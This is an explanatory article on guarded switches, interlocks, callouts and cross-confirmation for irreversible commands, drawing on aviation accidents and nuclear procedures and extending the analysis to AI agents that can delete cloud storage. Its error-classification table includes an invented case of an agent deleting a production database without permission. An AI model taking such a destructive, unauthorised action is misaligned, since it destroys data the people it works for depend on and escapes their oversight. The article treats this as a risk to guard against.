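# Guarded controls and two-person confirmation of irreversible actions in aviation, nuclear operations and AI-run infrastructure

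## Irreversible commands and the errors that lead to them

Guarded controls and two-person confirmation are safeguards on commands that nobody can undo in time. Aircraft makers fit locks and covers to certain cockpit switches, nuclear plants assign a second worker to certain steps, and nuclear forces forbid anyone to act alone on a weapon. The same problem now exists in computing, where an AI agent (a language-model system that issues commands through tools as well as producing text) can delete in a second what a company needs to stay in business.

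A small movement or a line of text can have effects that nobody can correct in time. A pilot can cut off fuel to an engine in flight by moving a switch, and a missile officer can launch a missile by turning a key. An engineer, or an AI agent working on the engineer's behalf, can type a command that deletes a storage volume, the virtual disk on which a cloud provider keeps a customer's data. The designer cannot simply remove these controls, because somebody may one day have a legitimate need for them. A pilot may have to cut off the fuel feeding an engine fire, a nuclear deterrent works only if it can be launched, and unused volumes cost money every month.

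### Reversible for how long?

Whether a command is irreversible usually depends on both the action and the time available to reverse it, as a recent crash shows.

On 12 June 2025 Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, took off normally from Ahmedabad. Three seconds after liftoff, the switches controlling fuel to both engines moved to "cutoff", according to the Indian investigators' preliminary findings reported by Michigan Public (2025). The crash killed 260 people. A pilot can often restart a jet engine in the air. When a fuel switch is returned to "run" in flight, the engine's control computer automatically manages the relight and the recovery of thrust, according to a passage of the preliminary report quoted by ThePrint. On Flight 171 the switches returned to "run" 10 to 14 seconds after the cutoff, according to *Fuel to Air India 171's engines was cut off* in the Financial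 Times. One engine then showed signs of recovery, according to *'Engine 1 showed signs of recovery; Engine 2 failed'* in Business Today (2025), but the aircraft was too low for the recovery to finish. At cruising altitude, the same cutoff and correction would probably have frightened the passengers without harming them.

An irreversible action, then, is an action whose effect nobody can undo in the time before harm follows. Three durations decide the matter: how long people take to notice, how long the undoing takes, and how long the harm takes to arrive. An action is reversible as long as

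$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{undo}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

For the fuel switch, all three terms are measured in seconds or minutes, and the last depends on altitude. For a ballistic missile in flight, the middle term is effectively infinite because nobody can call it back. For the storage volume, recovery depends on where the copies are. An engineer can restore the data in an afternoon from a copy kept elsewhere, but if the only copies were on the deleted volume, the deletion is final as soon as it completes.

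Errors that destroy both a user's work and the ability to restore it are an old problem in computing. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) describes an experimental text editor that treated typed letters as either text or commands, depending on the editor's mode. A user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the editor was in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript, and then the ability to undo the damage.

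Designers can also delay the harm from a command to leave time to reverse it. In *Prefer undo to confirmation steps*, Matuschak gives the example of Gmail, which holds a message for several seconds after the user presses "send" so that the user can recall it. He prefers this to a dialog box asking whether the user is sure. That seems right for email, and a cloud provider could similarly hold a deleted volume for a week. Delay is much less attractive when a crew needs to cut off the fuel supply to a burning engine.

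### Critical steps

The nuclear industry calls actions of this kind critical steps. The *INL Human Performance Improvement Guide* (Boyce, Bush and colleagues, 2020), written for Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research site, defines a critical step as one that is within the workers' control, is "typically irreversible", and could lead to injury, damage or an interrupted mission if performed incorrectly. The guide distinguishes this from a "risk important step", which could harm the overall success of the process if performed incorrectly, a definition that does not require the damage to be permanent.

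The U.S. Department of Energy's older *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009), which draws heavily on practice in commercial nuclear power, defines a critical step more strictly, as one that will cause irreversible harm to equipment, people or the environment if someone performs it improperly. This definition is more useful because it requires the harm, rather than the step, to be irreversible. Deleting an empty volume is as final as deleting a full one, but it doesn't need a second person's approval. Serious errors are also often reversible. A wrong network setting can take a shop's website down for an afternoon and cost more than a lost file often does, but an engineer can bring the site back by restoring the old setting.

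It is important to keep the number of steps classed as critical small. Boyce and colleagues tell planners to assume that the unwanted outcome of each critical step has a probability of 100 per cent, and only then to judge whether the defences around the step are good enough. This is sensible for an engine's fuel supply, but applying it to every step in a working day would halt the work or, more likely, teach everyone to ignore the method.

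The Idaho guide, however, describes an error as "something you didn't intend to do". Read literally, this leaves out the worker who misjudges the situation and then flawlessly performs the step he intended. A finer classification has to start from what the person meant to do.

### Four ways to give a wrong command

Most of the error categories used here come from the British psychologist James Reason. In the chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, he sorts failures by asking in turn whether the person intended to act, whether the action went as planned, and whether it achieved what the person wanted. A "no" to each question identifies a different kind of failure, and each kind can end in an irreversible command. Deliberate acts by people with no right to take them need a separate category.

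Accidental activation happens without any intention to act, as when a sleeve catches a lever or a dropped clipboard lands on a keyboard. Reason calls this an involuntary action, not an error, because there was no intention for the action to depart from. It is still the first thing a switch designer has to rule out, and it is one reason fuel switches have a locking feature. Investigators of the Ahmedabad crash noted, as Fortune (2025) reported, that the US Federal Aviation Administration had issued a bulletin in 2018 about the lock's potential disengagement. The agency had not considered the problem an unsafe condition, and Air India told the investigators that it had not carried out the suggested inspections. None of this establishes that the lock failed. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other answers that he did not. The preliminary report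 gave no cause, and that exchange is compatible with more than one of the four ways.

A slip is the right intention carried out wrongly. Norman originally defined it as performing an action that was not what the person intended. His later book, *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), describes how he poured milk into his coffee and then put the coffee in the refrigerator, which was the right action on the wrong object. A pilot makes the same kind of error by reaching for one switch and moving its neighbour. Such errors become more likely the more the right and wrong objects resemble each other, and the more such objects there are within reach. A row of identical switches therefore makes them likely, and a long list of storage volumes with machine-generated names must be at least as bad.

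Practice makes slips more frequent. Skilled people perform routine sequences without thinking about them, and a familiar sequence can replace the intended one. Norman describes meaning to drive to the fish store and driving home instead. Reason attributes about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips to strong habits intruding in this way. This suggests that an extra movement an operator makes many times a day, such as lifting a cover or pressing "yes", can become part of the habit and stop protecting against slips.

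People also catch many of their own slips, but only if they compare the result with the intention at the right level. Norman reports a driver who wanted the passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window" instead. The confused passenger asked several times what he should do, and each time the driver repeated the request to adjust the window. Norman thinks the driver missed the slip because he was checking whether the word came out properly, and it did. So a question from a second person does not always expose a slip, even when the slip is harmless and both people want to get it right.

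James Reason argues that a terrible outcome can follow from an ordinary error. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster causes mild embarrassment, while moving the wrong control in a nuclear plant can contribute to a catastrophe. He cites an operator's slip at Chernobyl in 1986 as one necessary part of the chain of events that led to the disaster. The psychology is the same in the kitchen and the plant, which is a good reason to put more effort into improving the control and its surroundings than into exhorting the operator.

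A mistake is a wrong intention carried out correctly. In Reason's example, a family doctor sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and fails to recognise meningitis, because the doctor applies a rule that normally works and misses the sign that it does not apply. Other mistakes come from faulty knowledge. *The Design of Everyday Things* mentions a Boeing 767 whose fuel load was calculated in pounds instead of kilograms. For irreversible commands in an aircraft, the most important mistake is confidently shutting down a healthy engine, as in the 1989 Kegworth crash. People find it harder to notice their own mistakes than their own slips, because the monitoring that Norman describes compares what a person did with what the person meant to do, and after a mistake the two match.

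The line between slips and mistakes is not always clear. Suppose an engineer types a correct deletion command into the live system, thinking it is the test system. Norman classes this kind of error as a slip, a "mode error", although he concedes that the person formed and carried out the intention properly and only misread the situation. For choosing a safeguard, the label matters less than whether a clear look at the target would have revealed the problem. It would have in this case, though looking again at the same child might not have been enough for the doctor.

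An unauthorised act is an action taken on purpose by someone or something not permitted to take it. The literature on error covers such acts only briefly. *The Design of Everyday Things* excludes deliberate violations from its scope, and the Department of Energy's handbook discusses them mainly to distinguish them from errors, adding that most are well intentioned and that they are rarely sabotage. Violations also include more than unauthorised acts. A technician who skips a check on a valve he is permitted to operate, for example, has broken a rule without acting outside his authority. The handbook lists the circumstances that prompt people to break rules, and the three most influential are a low chance of detection, no authority in the immediate vicinity, and pressure from the work group. A second person in the room makes detection more likely and may provide the missing authority, but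 can also add to the group pressure.

The categories apply to all three of the opening commands. The cases below are invented.

| | Engine fuel switch | Missile launch key | Storage volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental activation | A bag knocks the switch | A technician's tool closes the launch circuit | A stray keystroke runs a half-typed command |
| Slip | The pilot means the left engine and moves the right switch | An officer rehearsing a launch turns the key on the live panel | The engineer selects the next volume in the list |
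| Mistake | The pilot shuts down an engine wrongly believed to be on fire | The crew accepts a false order as genuine | The engineer deletes a volume wrongly believed to be unused |
| Unauthorised act | An intruder in the cockpit cuts the fuel | An officer launches without an order | An agent deletes a production database without permission |

### What a safeguard stops and what it costs

Any device that protects an irreversible command should be judged by which of the four errors it stops and how much it hinders someone who needs to act at once.

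Barfield, a writer on interface design, observes that many dangerous controls also serve a vital safety function, such as fire extinguishers, the emergency brake on a train and the emergency door of an aircraft. He says a safety catch should permit only intentional use, and should let a person who intends to use the control do so simply and quickly. This is a good standard for preventing accidental activation and many slips. It does not stop a pilot who has misread his instruments or an officer acting without orders, because both intend what they do, and a catch that met the standard would make it easy for them.

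Some commands can be delayed much longer than others. When an engine is on fire, seconds matter. A missile force that expects to come under attack may have minutes, so its planners worry about failing to launch as well as launching wrongly. Deleting a storage volume can nearly always wait until the next day. There are a few exceptions, such as a disk that is leaking customers' data, but otherwise a safeguard that would be intolerable in a cockpit causes almost no inconvenience.

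A guard is a cover, lock or gate that requires an extra deliberate movement before anyone can operate the control. An interlock blocks a command, even a deliberate one, unless a measured condition holds. A callout is a fixed spoken statement of an action and its target, to which a second person must respond. Cross-confirmation requires a second crew member to check and agree before anyone moves a listed control. In concurrent verification, two people work side by side and separately confirm a component's condition before, during and after the action. In independent verification, the second person checks the result later, without having seen or heard the first person act. The two-person rule forbids anyone to act alone and requires two qualified people, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. An approval prompt halts an AI agent until someone accepts or refuses its proposed command.

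## Switch covers, locking levers and interlocks

A single push from a finger or a falling clipboard can activate an unguarded switch. A guard requires someone to lift, pull or slide something first. Falling objects rarely make both movements in the right order, so guards are very good at preventing accidental activation. They do much less to stop people, who can make both movements without thinking.

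### From one movement to two

The most familiar guard is a hinged cover, usually red, over a toggle switch. The pilot flips up the cover and then moves the switch. Under *MS25223H*, a US military standard for one such cover, opening the cover must not move the switch contacts. Otherwise, lifting it would already give part of the command. On some designs, closing the cover pushes the lever back to neutral, so a crew cannot leave the switch on with the cover closed. A guard can be easy to open, as long as opening it is a separate act. On some control sticks, a light spring keeps the cover shut, and a pilot wearing gloves can open it with one thumb.

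A lift-to-move lever builds the guard into the switch itself. Boeing uses this design for the fuel control switches on many of its airliners. *Engine Fuel and Control* (2018), the US Federal Aviation Administration's bulletin on these locks, describes a locking feature that holds the lever at "run" or "cutoff", so the pilot must lift the lever while moving it between the two positions. The design has no cover that someone could leave open. But the pilot lifts and moves the lever with one hand in a single gesture, which probably becomes a habit more easily than opening a cover does.

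A gate is a step or notch in a lever's slot that stops the lever until the pilot lifts it or moves it sideways. Pilot DAR (2026), a contributor to the pilots' forum PPRuNe, distinguishes gates from guards, using the Twin Otter, a small turboprop, as an example. Its condition levers have a guard, a clear plastic shield that the pilot has to move before pulling them towards engine shutdown, while its propeller levers have gates. The distinction is useful to a mechanic, but it matters less for preventing errors because both devices require an extra deliberate movement.

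Mechanics also secure some emergency controls with thin copper wire that snaps when a pilot pulls hard enough. The wire mainly adds effort rather than a separate movement. Its main use may be that the next crew can tell from a broken wire that somebody has operated the control.

Distinct shapes let an operator feel that a control is the wrong one, and spacing keeps the wrong control away from a hand reaching for the right one, both without adding a movement. During the Second World War, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis studied American bomber pilots who retracted the landing gear after touching down when they meant to retract the flaps. The two controls were side by side and felt alike, so he put a small wheel on the landing gear control and a wedge on the flap control. US rules still require a wheel-shaped knob for the landing gear and a flap-shaped knob for the flaps on large airliners.

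A little probability explains both the strength of guards and their main weakness. The chance that something makes both movements is

$$P(\text{both}) = P(\text{first}) \times P(\text{second} \mid \text{first}).$$

As an invented example, a stray knock might open a switch cover once in a thousand contacts, and then move the switch in one of every thousand cases where the cover opens. The guard would cut the risk of moving the switch accidentally from one in a thousand to one in a million. But a pilot who has opened the same cover and moved the same switch on every flight for ten years will almost always move the switch after opening the cover, so the guard hardly reduces the risk. The benefit of a guard therefore depends on how often people use it for legitimate reasons.

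### What designers must provide

The best-known general standard is the US military's MIL-STD-1472. A 1992 change notice to an older edition, *Human Engineering Design Criteria for Military Systems, Equipment and Facilities*, requires a channel or cover guard on a push button "when it is imperative to prevent accidental actuation". An open cover must not get in the way of the protected button or its neighbours. The word "imperative" leaves the designer to decide which accidents are serious enough to require a guard.

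A later edition, the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (1999), sets general design criteria for military systems, equipment and facilities. It lists several ways to prevent accidental operation of a control. Designers can put the control where people are unlikely to bump it, recess it, cover it, make it stiff, or require a sideways movement out of a notch, but they may not use safety wire. The method must still let the operator act within the time available, a requirement close to the one Barfield proposed for safety catches. For nuclear control rooms, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines, NUREG-0700, recommend similar methods.

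US airworthiness rules for large aircraft require manufacturers to place cockpit controls where the crew can reach them conveniently without confusing them or operating them by accident. The rules are more specific about engine controls, which must be placed so that nobody entering, leaving or moving normally about the cockpit can knock them. If a thrust lever also shuts off the fuel, it needs a positive lock or stop at idle, and the pilot must make a separate and distinct movement to go beyond it. Manufacturers must guard the valves that cut off fuel in an engine fire against accidental operation and give the crew a way to reopen them in flight, which lets the crew reverse a mistaken closure while the aircraft still has altitude to spare.

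Nearly all of these requirements are meant to prevent inadvertent operation. None of them stops a pilot who deliberately shuts down an engine but has picked the wrong one.

A guard can also cause harm if it breaks. Niles, in *FAA Issues Seat Switch Guard AD For 787s*, describes a Boeing 787 flying from Sydney to Auckland. A flight attendant bumped the switch that moves a pilot's seat. The guard was loose and jammed the switch in the forward position, and as a result the control yoke ended up fully forward. The manoeuvre threw unbelted passengers and crew about the cabin and seriously injured some of them. Without the guard, the bump would presumably have moved the seat only briefly. The FAA had heard of at least five other problems with the switch, and ordered airlines to inspect the switches on both pilots' seats.

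### Confusing one control with another

Guards do not reliably stop slips. *Cockpit Control Confusion*, an Airbus article for airline crews, describes a case in which a pilot operated a control that needs two movements when they wanted one that needs a single movement.

Shortly after a vehicle began pushing an Airbus A319 back from its gate, the first officer called out that he was starting engine one, and the captain acknowledged. The first officer then set the parking brake instead of turning the engine mode selector. The aircraft stopped so abruptly that its nose wheel jumped out of the vehicle's clamp and lodged on top of the vehicle, turned by more than 90 degrees. Two cabin crew members who were demonstrating the safety equipment received minor injuries.

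To start the engine, the first officer only had to turn a selector clockwise. To set the parking brake, a pilot has to pull the handle, turn it clockwise and release it. The extra pull did not alert him to his mistake. Pulling the brake handle is much like lifting a fuel switch, so this is direct evidence that a practised pilot can operate a two-movement control by mistake.

The shape of the handle did not help either, and may have made things worse. Airbus observes that many pilots put a hand on the parking brake without looking, because they know its shape so well. A distinctive shape is meant to help pilots feel when they have the wrong control, but it also lets them stop looking, and then they notice a mistake only if they are paying attention to what they feel.

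A designer would expect some of the other confusions on Airbus's list. On the A320, pilots mix up the "expedite" and "approach" buttons, which are next to each other and have a similar shape. On the A220, they confuse the autopilot switch with the autothrottle switch. But pilots also confuse the landing-gear lever with the flap lever, although the levers have different shapes and are on different panels. Chapanis's shape-coded knobs can help a pilot who has reached for the wrong control, but they help less when the pilot has begun the wrong action out of habit.

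A control's distance from the pilot also affects the risk of error. According to Airbus, pilots flying from the left seat are more likely to press "expedite" by mistake because that button is on the left side of its panel, and monitoring pilots in the right seat are more likely to confuse the flap lever, which is on the right of the pedestal. A designer could therefore move a dangerous control further away, but it would then take longer to reach in an emergency.

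These slips are more common among experienced pilots and on frequently used controls, so conventional training does not reduce them. Redesign is also difficult because many thousands of pilots already know the existing layout. Airbus mostly asks crews to keep their hands off a control until they need it, look at it before moving it, and check the result afterwards. Some airlines have added spoken callouts. Nobody knows how common the errors are, because the aircraft usually tolerates them and the pilot corrects them, so there seems to be nothing worth reporting.

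### The Delta 767 over the Pacific, 1987

On 30 June 1987, Delta Flight 810, a Boeing 767 with 194 passengers and a crew of eight, had just left Los Angeles for Cincinnati when an amber light warned of a minor problem in the electronic system that controls the engines' fuel flow. The pilot should have pulled back the throttle and pressed a square button to take manual control, a Boeing spokeswoman explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Can’t Explain How Delta Pilot Made Error* (1987). Instead, the captain pulled two round knobs two inches above the button, which cut off the fuel to both engines.

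The cabin went silent and the aircraft sank towards the ocean. According to the Los Angeles Times, it fell from 1,600 feet to about 600 feet before the crew restored power, about a minute after the shutdown. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Boeing 767-232 N103DA, Tuesday 30 June 1987* (2012) gives the shutdown altitude as about 2,200 feet and the restart altitude as 600. Nobody was seriously hurt and the flight continued to Cincinnati, which infuriated some passengers' relatives.

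Boeing's spokeswoman could not understand how anyone would confuse a square button with round knobs, and at that point the investigators and the airline could not explain it either. Research on slips suggests that a strong habit could have replaced a rare action with a common one that begins in almost the same place. Pilots of this aircraft cut off the fuel at the end of every flight but seldom have to switch the electronic engine control to manual. Nobody established that this is what happened, but it would explain why the captain made two pulls when he meant to make one push, which is hard to explain if his hand simply landed two inches off target.

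The FAA responded with an emergency order requiring a safety guard between the switches within 10 days on all 77 Boeing 767s in use in the United States and on 30 domestic Boeing 757s, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Los Angeles Times. Aviation Safety Network confirms that guards were installed and says the incident was reportedly the second of its kind.

A barrier between the button and the knobs is a sensible remedy if the captain reached for the wrong control by mistake. If he chose the wrong action, the benefit is less certain, although a new obstacle in a familiar place may interrupt a habit until the pilot gets used to it. The order was still right, because the guard was inexpensive and an engine shutdown at 1,600 feet is dangerous. Aviation Safety Network also blames the captain for failing to coordinate with his copilot, which suggests a different safeguard: requiring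 another pilot to agree before anyone moves such a control.

### The fuel switches on Air India 171

Thirty-eight years later, the fuel switches of another Boeing, Air India Flight 171, moved to cutoff soon after takeoff. Fortune reported from the preliminary findings that they moved one after the other, about one second apart. The aircraft was at about 625 feet when the engines stopped, and the crew had 29 seconds before impact, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026). Delta's crew had their engines running again at roughly the same height.

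The 2018 bulletin concerns the locking feature that makes these switches guarded controls. Operators of Boeing 737s had reported fuel control switches installed with the feature disengaged. A pilot could move such a switch between "run" and "cutoff" without lifting it, and the FAA warned that inadvertent operation could shut down an engine in flight. Boeing told the agency that the design was similar on other models, so the bulletin also covered the 787 and many older types, from the 717 to the MD-11.

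The FAA recommended that, with the aircraft on the ground, a mechanic try to move the switch without lifting it. If it moves, the lock is disengaged and the airline should replace the switch at the earliest opportunity. For certain 737s, the agency also recommended a new part with an improved locking feature, whether or not the old one passed this test. It offered no such part for the 787. These recommendations were voluntary, which is the reason Air India gave for skipping the inspections.

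Air India replaced the throttle control module, which contains the fuel switches, in 2019 and again in 2023, according to maintenance records cited in AirlineRatings' *Which Airlines are Ordering Fuel Switch Checks and Why?*. The Hindustan Times adds that the aircraft had no recorded fuel-switch defect after 2023. This is mildly reassuring about wear but less so about the lock, because the bulletin arose from switches installed with the locking feature disengaged, and a replacement module could have the same fault.

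If both locks were engaged and both levers physically moved, something lifted and shifted the two levers within about a second, which a casual knock would be unlikely to do. The movement could still have been a slip, a mistake or a deliberate act, and only the investigators can establish whether both conditions held. According to NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026), the preliminary report did not identify which pilot asked about the cutoff and which denied it.

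After the Flight 171 crash, Air India checked the locking mechanisms across its 787 and 737 fleets and found no problems, according to AVweb's *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (2026). On 2 February 2026, a pilot reported a possible fuel-switch defect on a 787 that had flown from London to Bengaluru as flight AI132. India's aviation regulator directed Boeing to test the switch's locking mechanism in Seattle. Boeing found no abnormality in the mechanism, including its detents, the notches that hold the lever in position, according to Eastern Eye's *India says no defect found in Air India Boeing 787 fuel switch* (2026). Boeing was still inspecting the complete thrust control module. This result is some evidence about the design but little about the two switches on Flight 171.

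Investigators had not published a cause by late 2026. On 18 November, the Indian government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stages, in a case where the captain's father and others want an independent inquiry. The judges adjourned the case for two weeks, according to Saxena (2026) in *‘In Final Stage…’, Centre To SC On Probe Into Ahmedabad Air India*. NDTV Profit reported that investigators had by then prepared a transcript of the cockpit recording and carried out a psychological autopsy, which reconstructs a dead person's state of mind.

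The Federation of Indian Pilots wants investigators to look harder at the electrical system of the Air India jet that crashed in Ahmedabad. On 30 November it asked for a review of the jet's full technical history, including a serious electrical failure in January 2022, according to Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*. The federation does not claim that the failure contributed to the crash. The government had not set a date for the final report, according to Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026).

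### Interlocks demand a condition

A guard asks the operator for more effort, and anyone willing to make the effort gets through. An interlock asks for a fact about the world. A microwave oven will not run with its door open, however firmly or sincerely the cook presses "start". In logical form, with a guard the command takes effect if

$$\text{first movement} \land \text{second movement},$$

and with an interlock it takes effect if

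$$\text{movement} \land \text{measured condition}.$$

MIL-STD-1472 also uses "interlock" for a control that only needs an extra sideways movement, which is a guard in the sense used above for cockpit switches. The distinction is useful because an operator can make the extra movement himself but cannot meet the condition an interlock requires just by trying harder.

Airliners have many interlocks, such as the latch that holds the Boeing 737's landing-gear lever down while the aircraft is on the ground, so that a pilot cannot retract the wheels at the gate. Sensors can fail, and a crew in the air with a faulty sensor still has to raise the gear, so the lever has an override trigger that releases the latch. This reduces the interlock to a guard for pilots who are confident that the sensor is wrong, because they can bypass it with one extra movement. Some of them will be mistaken. Without the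 override, however, the crew would depend entirely on the sensor.

Every interlock also relies on an indirect measurement, because a machine can only measure something related to the condition the designer cares about. To determine whether an aircraft has landed, for example, an interlock may measure the compression of a landing-gear leg. If the measurement doesn't match the actual condition, the interlock either allows a dangerous command or blocks a necessary one. Designers have to decide which error is worse, and two accidents show why this is difficult.

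### A missing interlock on SpaceShipTwo

SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane that Scaled Composites built for the space tourism company Virgin Galactic. To slow down on its return from space, it could pivot its twin tail booms upwards into a position called the feather, which created drag as a shuttlecock's feathers do. The crew used one lever to unlock the tail, then separate handles to raise it.

On a SpaceShipTwo test flight over California on 31 October 2014, the copilot was supposed to release the tail locks during the climb, at 1.4 times the speed of sound. He released them at about 0.8 times. Neither pilot touched the handles that raised the tail, but air pushes the tail upwards as the craft accelerates through the speed of sound, and only the locks were strong enough to hold it down. The tail swung up and the craft broke apart within seconds. The copilot died, and the pilot parachuted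 down with serious injuries.

This system was designed to require two movements, first of an unlocking lever and then to give a command. It failed as a guard because the first movement alone was enough to destroy the craft in that part of the flight. A designer therefore has to identify the last movement that anyone can reverse, which can change with speed or altitude.

The copilot also had a reason to hurry. Returning from a great height without the feather would be dangerous, so if the locks stuck, the crew had to find out early enough to shut down the rocket motor. Under the procedure, they had to abandon the climb if the locks were still closed at 1.8 times the speed of sound. The copilot therefore had to open the locks neither too early nor too late, during a few seconds of heavy vibration, and only his own timing kept him from opening them too early.

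The US National Transportation Safety Board held Scaled Composites mainly responsible, because it had failed to consider and protect against a single human error causing a catastrophe. The board also cited time pressure, and vibration and loads that the copilot had not recently experienced. The emphasis on the company seems right, because it had assumed that a trained test pilot would not unlock the tail early, and an interlock removes the need for that assumption. The condition for releasing the interlock was easy to define, because the craft already measured its speed. Virgin Galactic later added a mechanism that blocks the lock lever during the dangerous phases of flight.

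### An interlock in the way at Warsaw

Lufthansa Flight 2904 had the opposite problem. When an airliner lands, panels called spoilers rise from the wings and press its weight onto the wheels, and thrust reversers redirect engine thrust forwards. Either can be disastrous in the air. In 1991 a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, killing all 223 people on board. Airbus had designed the A320, which entered service before that crash, so that these devices would deploy only when sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The reversers needed weight on both main landing-gear legs, while the ground spoilers needed either that or fast-spinning wheels on both sides.

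The crew of Flight 2904 approached Warsaw on 14 September 1993 in heavy rain, after a warning of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. They added speed and banked slightly, as pilots do for a crosswind. The wind had shifted and was pushing the aircraft from behind. It touched down fast and late, on its right wheels only. The left wheels followed about nine seconds later.

During those nine seconds the aircraft was on the runway in the ordinary sense, but neither measured condition was met. One leg carried too little weight and its wheel was not turning. The spoilers stayed down and the reversers closed while the aircraft used up more than a quarter of the runway. The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds after the left wheels touched. The A320 ran off the end and struck an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

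Polish investigators attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions after the wind-shear warning, but found that design features limiting the use of the brakes had also affected the outcome. The interlock worked as Airbus had designed it, and the same logic may well have prevented other accidents without anyone noticing. But the designers had assumed that a landing puts weight on both landing-gear legs almost at once, which may not happen when a crew follows the normal technique for a crosswind. The pilots could do little about the interlock from the cockpit except get the left wheels onto the ground.

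### Would an interlock suit the fuel switches?

An obvious proposal after Ahmedabad is an interlock that blocks fuel cutoff near the ground. The simplest version would block both switches below, say, 1,000 feet. It would prevent an early cutoff whether the cause was a knock, a slip or a false belief about the engines. But it would also prevent a crew about to crash-land in a field from cutting off the fuel before impact to reduce the risk of fire. And it would depend on an altitude reading that might be wrong.

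An interlock with a narrower condition has fewer drawbacks. On Embraer's E-Jets, the normal selector stops an engine only when that engine's thrust lever is at idle. The thrust levers are well forward during takeoff, so turning the selector by accident has no effect then. A pilot who wants to stop the engine can bring the lever back first, and in a fire can use a separate handle. This looks like a good compromise because the crew can meet the condition themselves, and doing so makes them reduce power before they shut the engine down. It also makes the interlock more like a guard, since a pilot who is convinced that the engine has failed will move the lever to idle and continue the shutdown.

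### Which wrong commands each device stops

The cases support the following rough judgements, which assume that the device is in good order. The loose seat-switch cover shows that this is not always true.

| | Accidental activation | Slip | Mistake | Unauthorised act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinged cover | Stops nearly all | Stops some, mainly on rarely used controls | No | No |
| Lift-to-move lever or gate | Stops most | Stops few once the movement is a habit | No | No |
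| Shape and spacing | Spacing stops some | Stop some, if the pilot is attending to the control | No | No |
| Interlock | Stops it whenever the condition is false | Stops it whenever the condition is false | Only if it measures the fact that the person has wrong | Only if it measures permission |

Interlocks protect against slips better than guards do, because they work whether or not anyone is paying attention. On SpaceShipTwo, a speed interlock would have held the lever whether the copilot was tired, rushed or alert. Interlocks can also stop some mistakes, such as raising the landing gear in the belief that the aircraft is airborne, because a sensor can measure well whether it is. If the crew is mistaken about which engine is failing, an interlock would need a more reliable diagnosis than theirs, and an engineer who could build one might do better to show it to the crew.

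Guards and interlocks have little effect on someone who deliberately misuses a control. A guard requires only a deliberate movement, which an intruder or a hostile pilot will readily make. The US rule on managing crew errors in large aircraft explicitly excludes errors that result from malicious intent, so it does not require manufacturers to design for them. An interlock can stop such a person if it checks for permission, such as a key or a valid code, as the code locks on nuclear weapons do. Even then, someone who legitimately holds the code can misuse it.

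## Callouts and cross-confirmation between two people

A pilot who has picked the wrong engine can lift its fuel switch as easily as the correct engine's. A spoken callout is meant to tell a colleague what the pilot is about to do and give the colleague time to notice the error and object. It takes a few seconds and needs no equipment, but it works only if the listener is paying attention.

### Exchanges that sound alike

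Airline crews routinely exchange fixed phrases and replies. These exchanges establish different things, and not all of them are checks.

Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, describe how airlines usually carry out challenge and response. The crew first sets up the cockpit from memory. One pilot then reads out each checklist item, both look at the control, and the other pilot states its condition. For "landing gear", the answer is "down, three green", referring to the lights that show the wheels are locked in place. The list backs up the crew's memory and the pilots back up each other, so the method is good for catching something that somebody forgot. But the check comes after the crew has set the controls, which is too late if one of the settings was irreversible.

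In a read-back, the person who receives a message repeats it so that the sender can check that it was received correctly. Degani and Wiener quote a crew who, while taxiing out and busy with checklists in a noisy cockpit, took "taxi short of taxiway Lima" to mean "taxi via taxiway Lima". A read-back gives the controller a chance to catch this kind of error, but it does not show that the instruction was sensible or that the pilot will follow it.

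Cross-confirmation happens before anyone moves the control. One pilot puts a hand on it and names it, and the other looks and then agrees or objects. Done properly, this shows that a second person has checked the target, but on a recording it can sound just like a read-back. A pilot who hears "engine one master off" and repeats it has shown that he heard the words, but he may not have looked at the lever, let alone the engine.

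### Shutting down an engine on an Airbus

Suppose the left engine of an Airbus A320 catches fire just after takeoff. A chime sounds repeatedly, red lights flash in front of the pilots, and a central screen, part of a system called ECAM, shows which engine is on fire and lists what to do. According to NASA's *A320 Alerting Issues*, a light in the engine's fire pushbutton on the overhead panel and another on the pedestal between the pilots also identify the engine.

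According to *ECAM Philosophy*, a set of training slides for the Airbus A330 and A340, the pilots take no action on a failure at takeoff until they are 400 feet above the ground and on a safe flight path. The pilot flying then orders "ECAM actions" and keeps control of the aircraft, while the pilot monitoring reads the list aloud and carries out most of it.

The first step is to bring the left thrust lever to idle. The pilot flying does this because thrust affects the flight path, and the monitoring pilot never touches the thrust levers, even when the step appears on the screen. The pilot flying puts his hand on the lever and asks "confirm?", and the monitoring pilot checks and answers. They swap roles for the engine master lever, which cuts off the fuel. The monitoring pilot puts his hand on it and asks, and moves it only after the pilot flying agrees. They do the same for the fire pushbutton,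 which isolates the engine from its fuel and hydraulic supplies and arms the extinguishers.

| Control | Who reads out the step | Who holds the control and asks | Who checks and answers | Who moves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust lever | Pilot monitoring | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring | Pilot flying |
| Engine master lever | Pilot monitoring | Pilot monitoring | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring |
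| Fire pushbutton | Pilot monitoring | Pilot monitoring | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring |

The order of the steps also helps, because the most easily reversed step comes first. If a crew idles the wrong engine, the engine display will show that the wrong engine has slowed down, and the crew can push the lever forward again in a second or two. Restarting an engine after cutting off its fuel takes longer, and the crew cannot recover extinguishing agent after discharging it.

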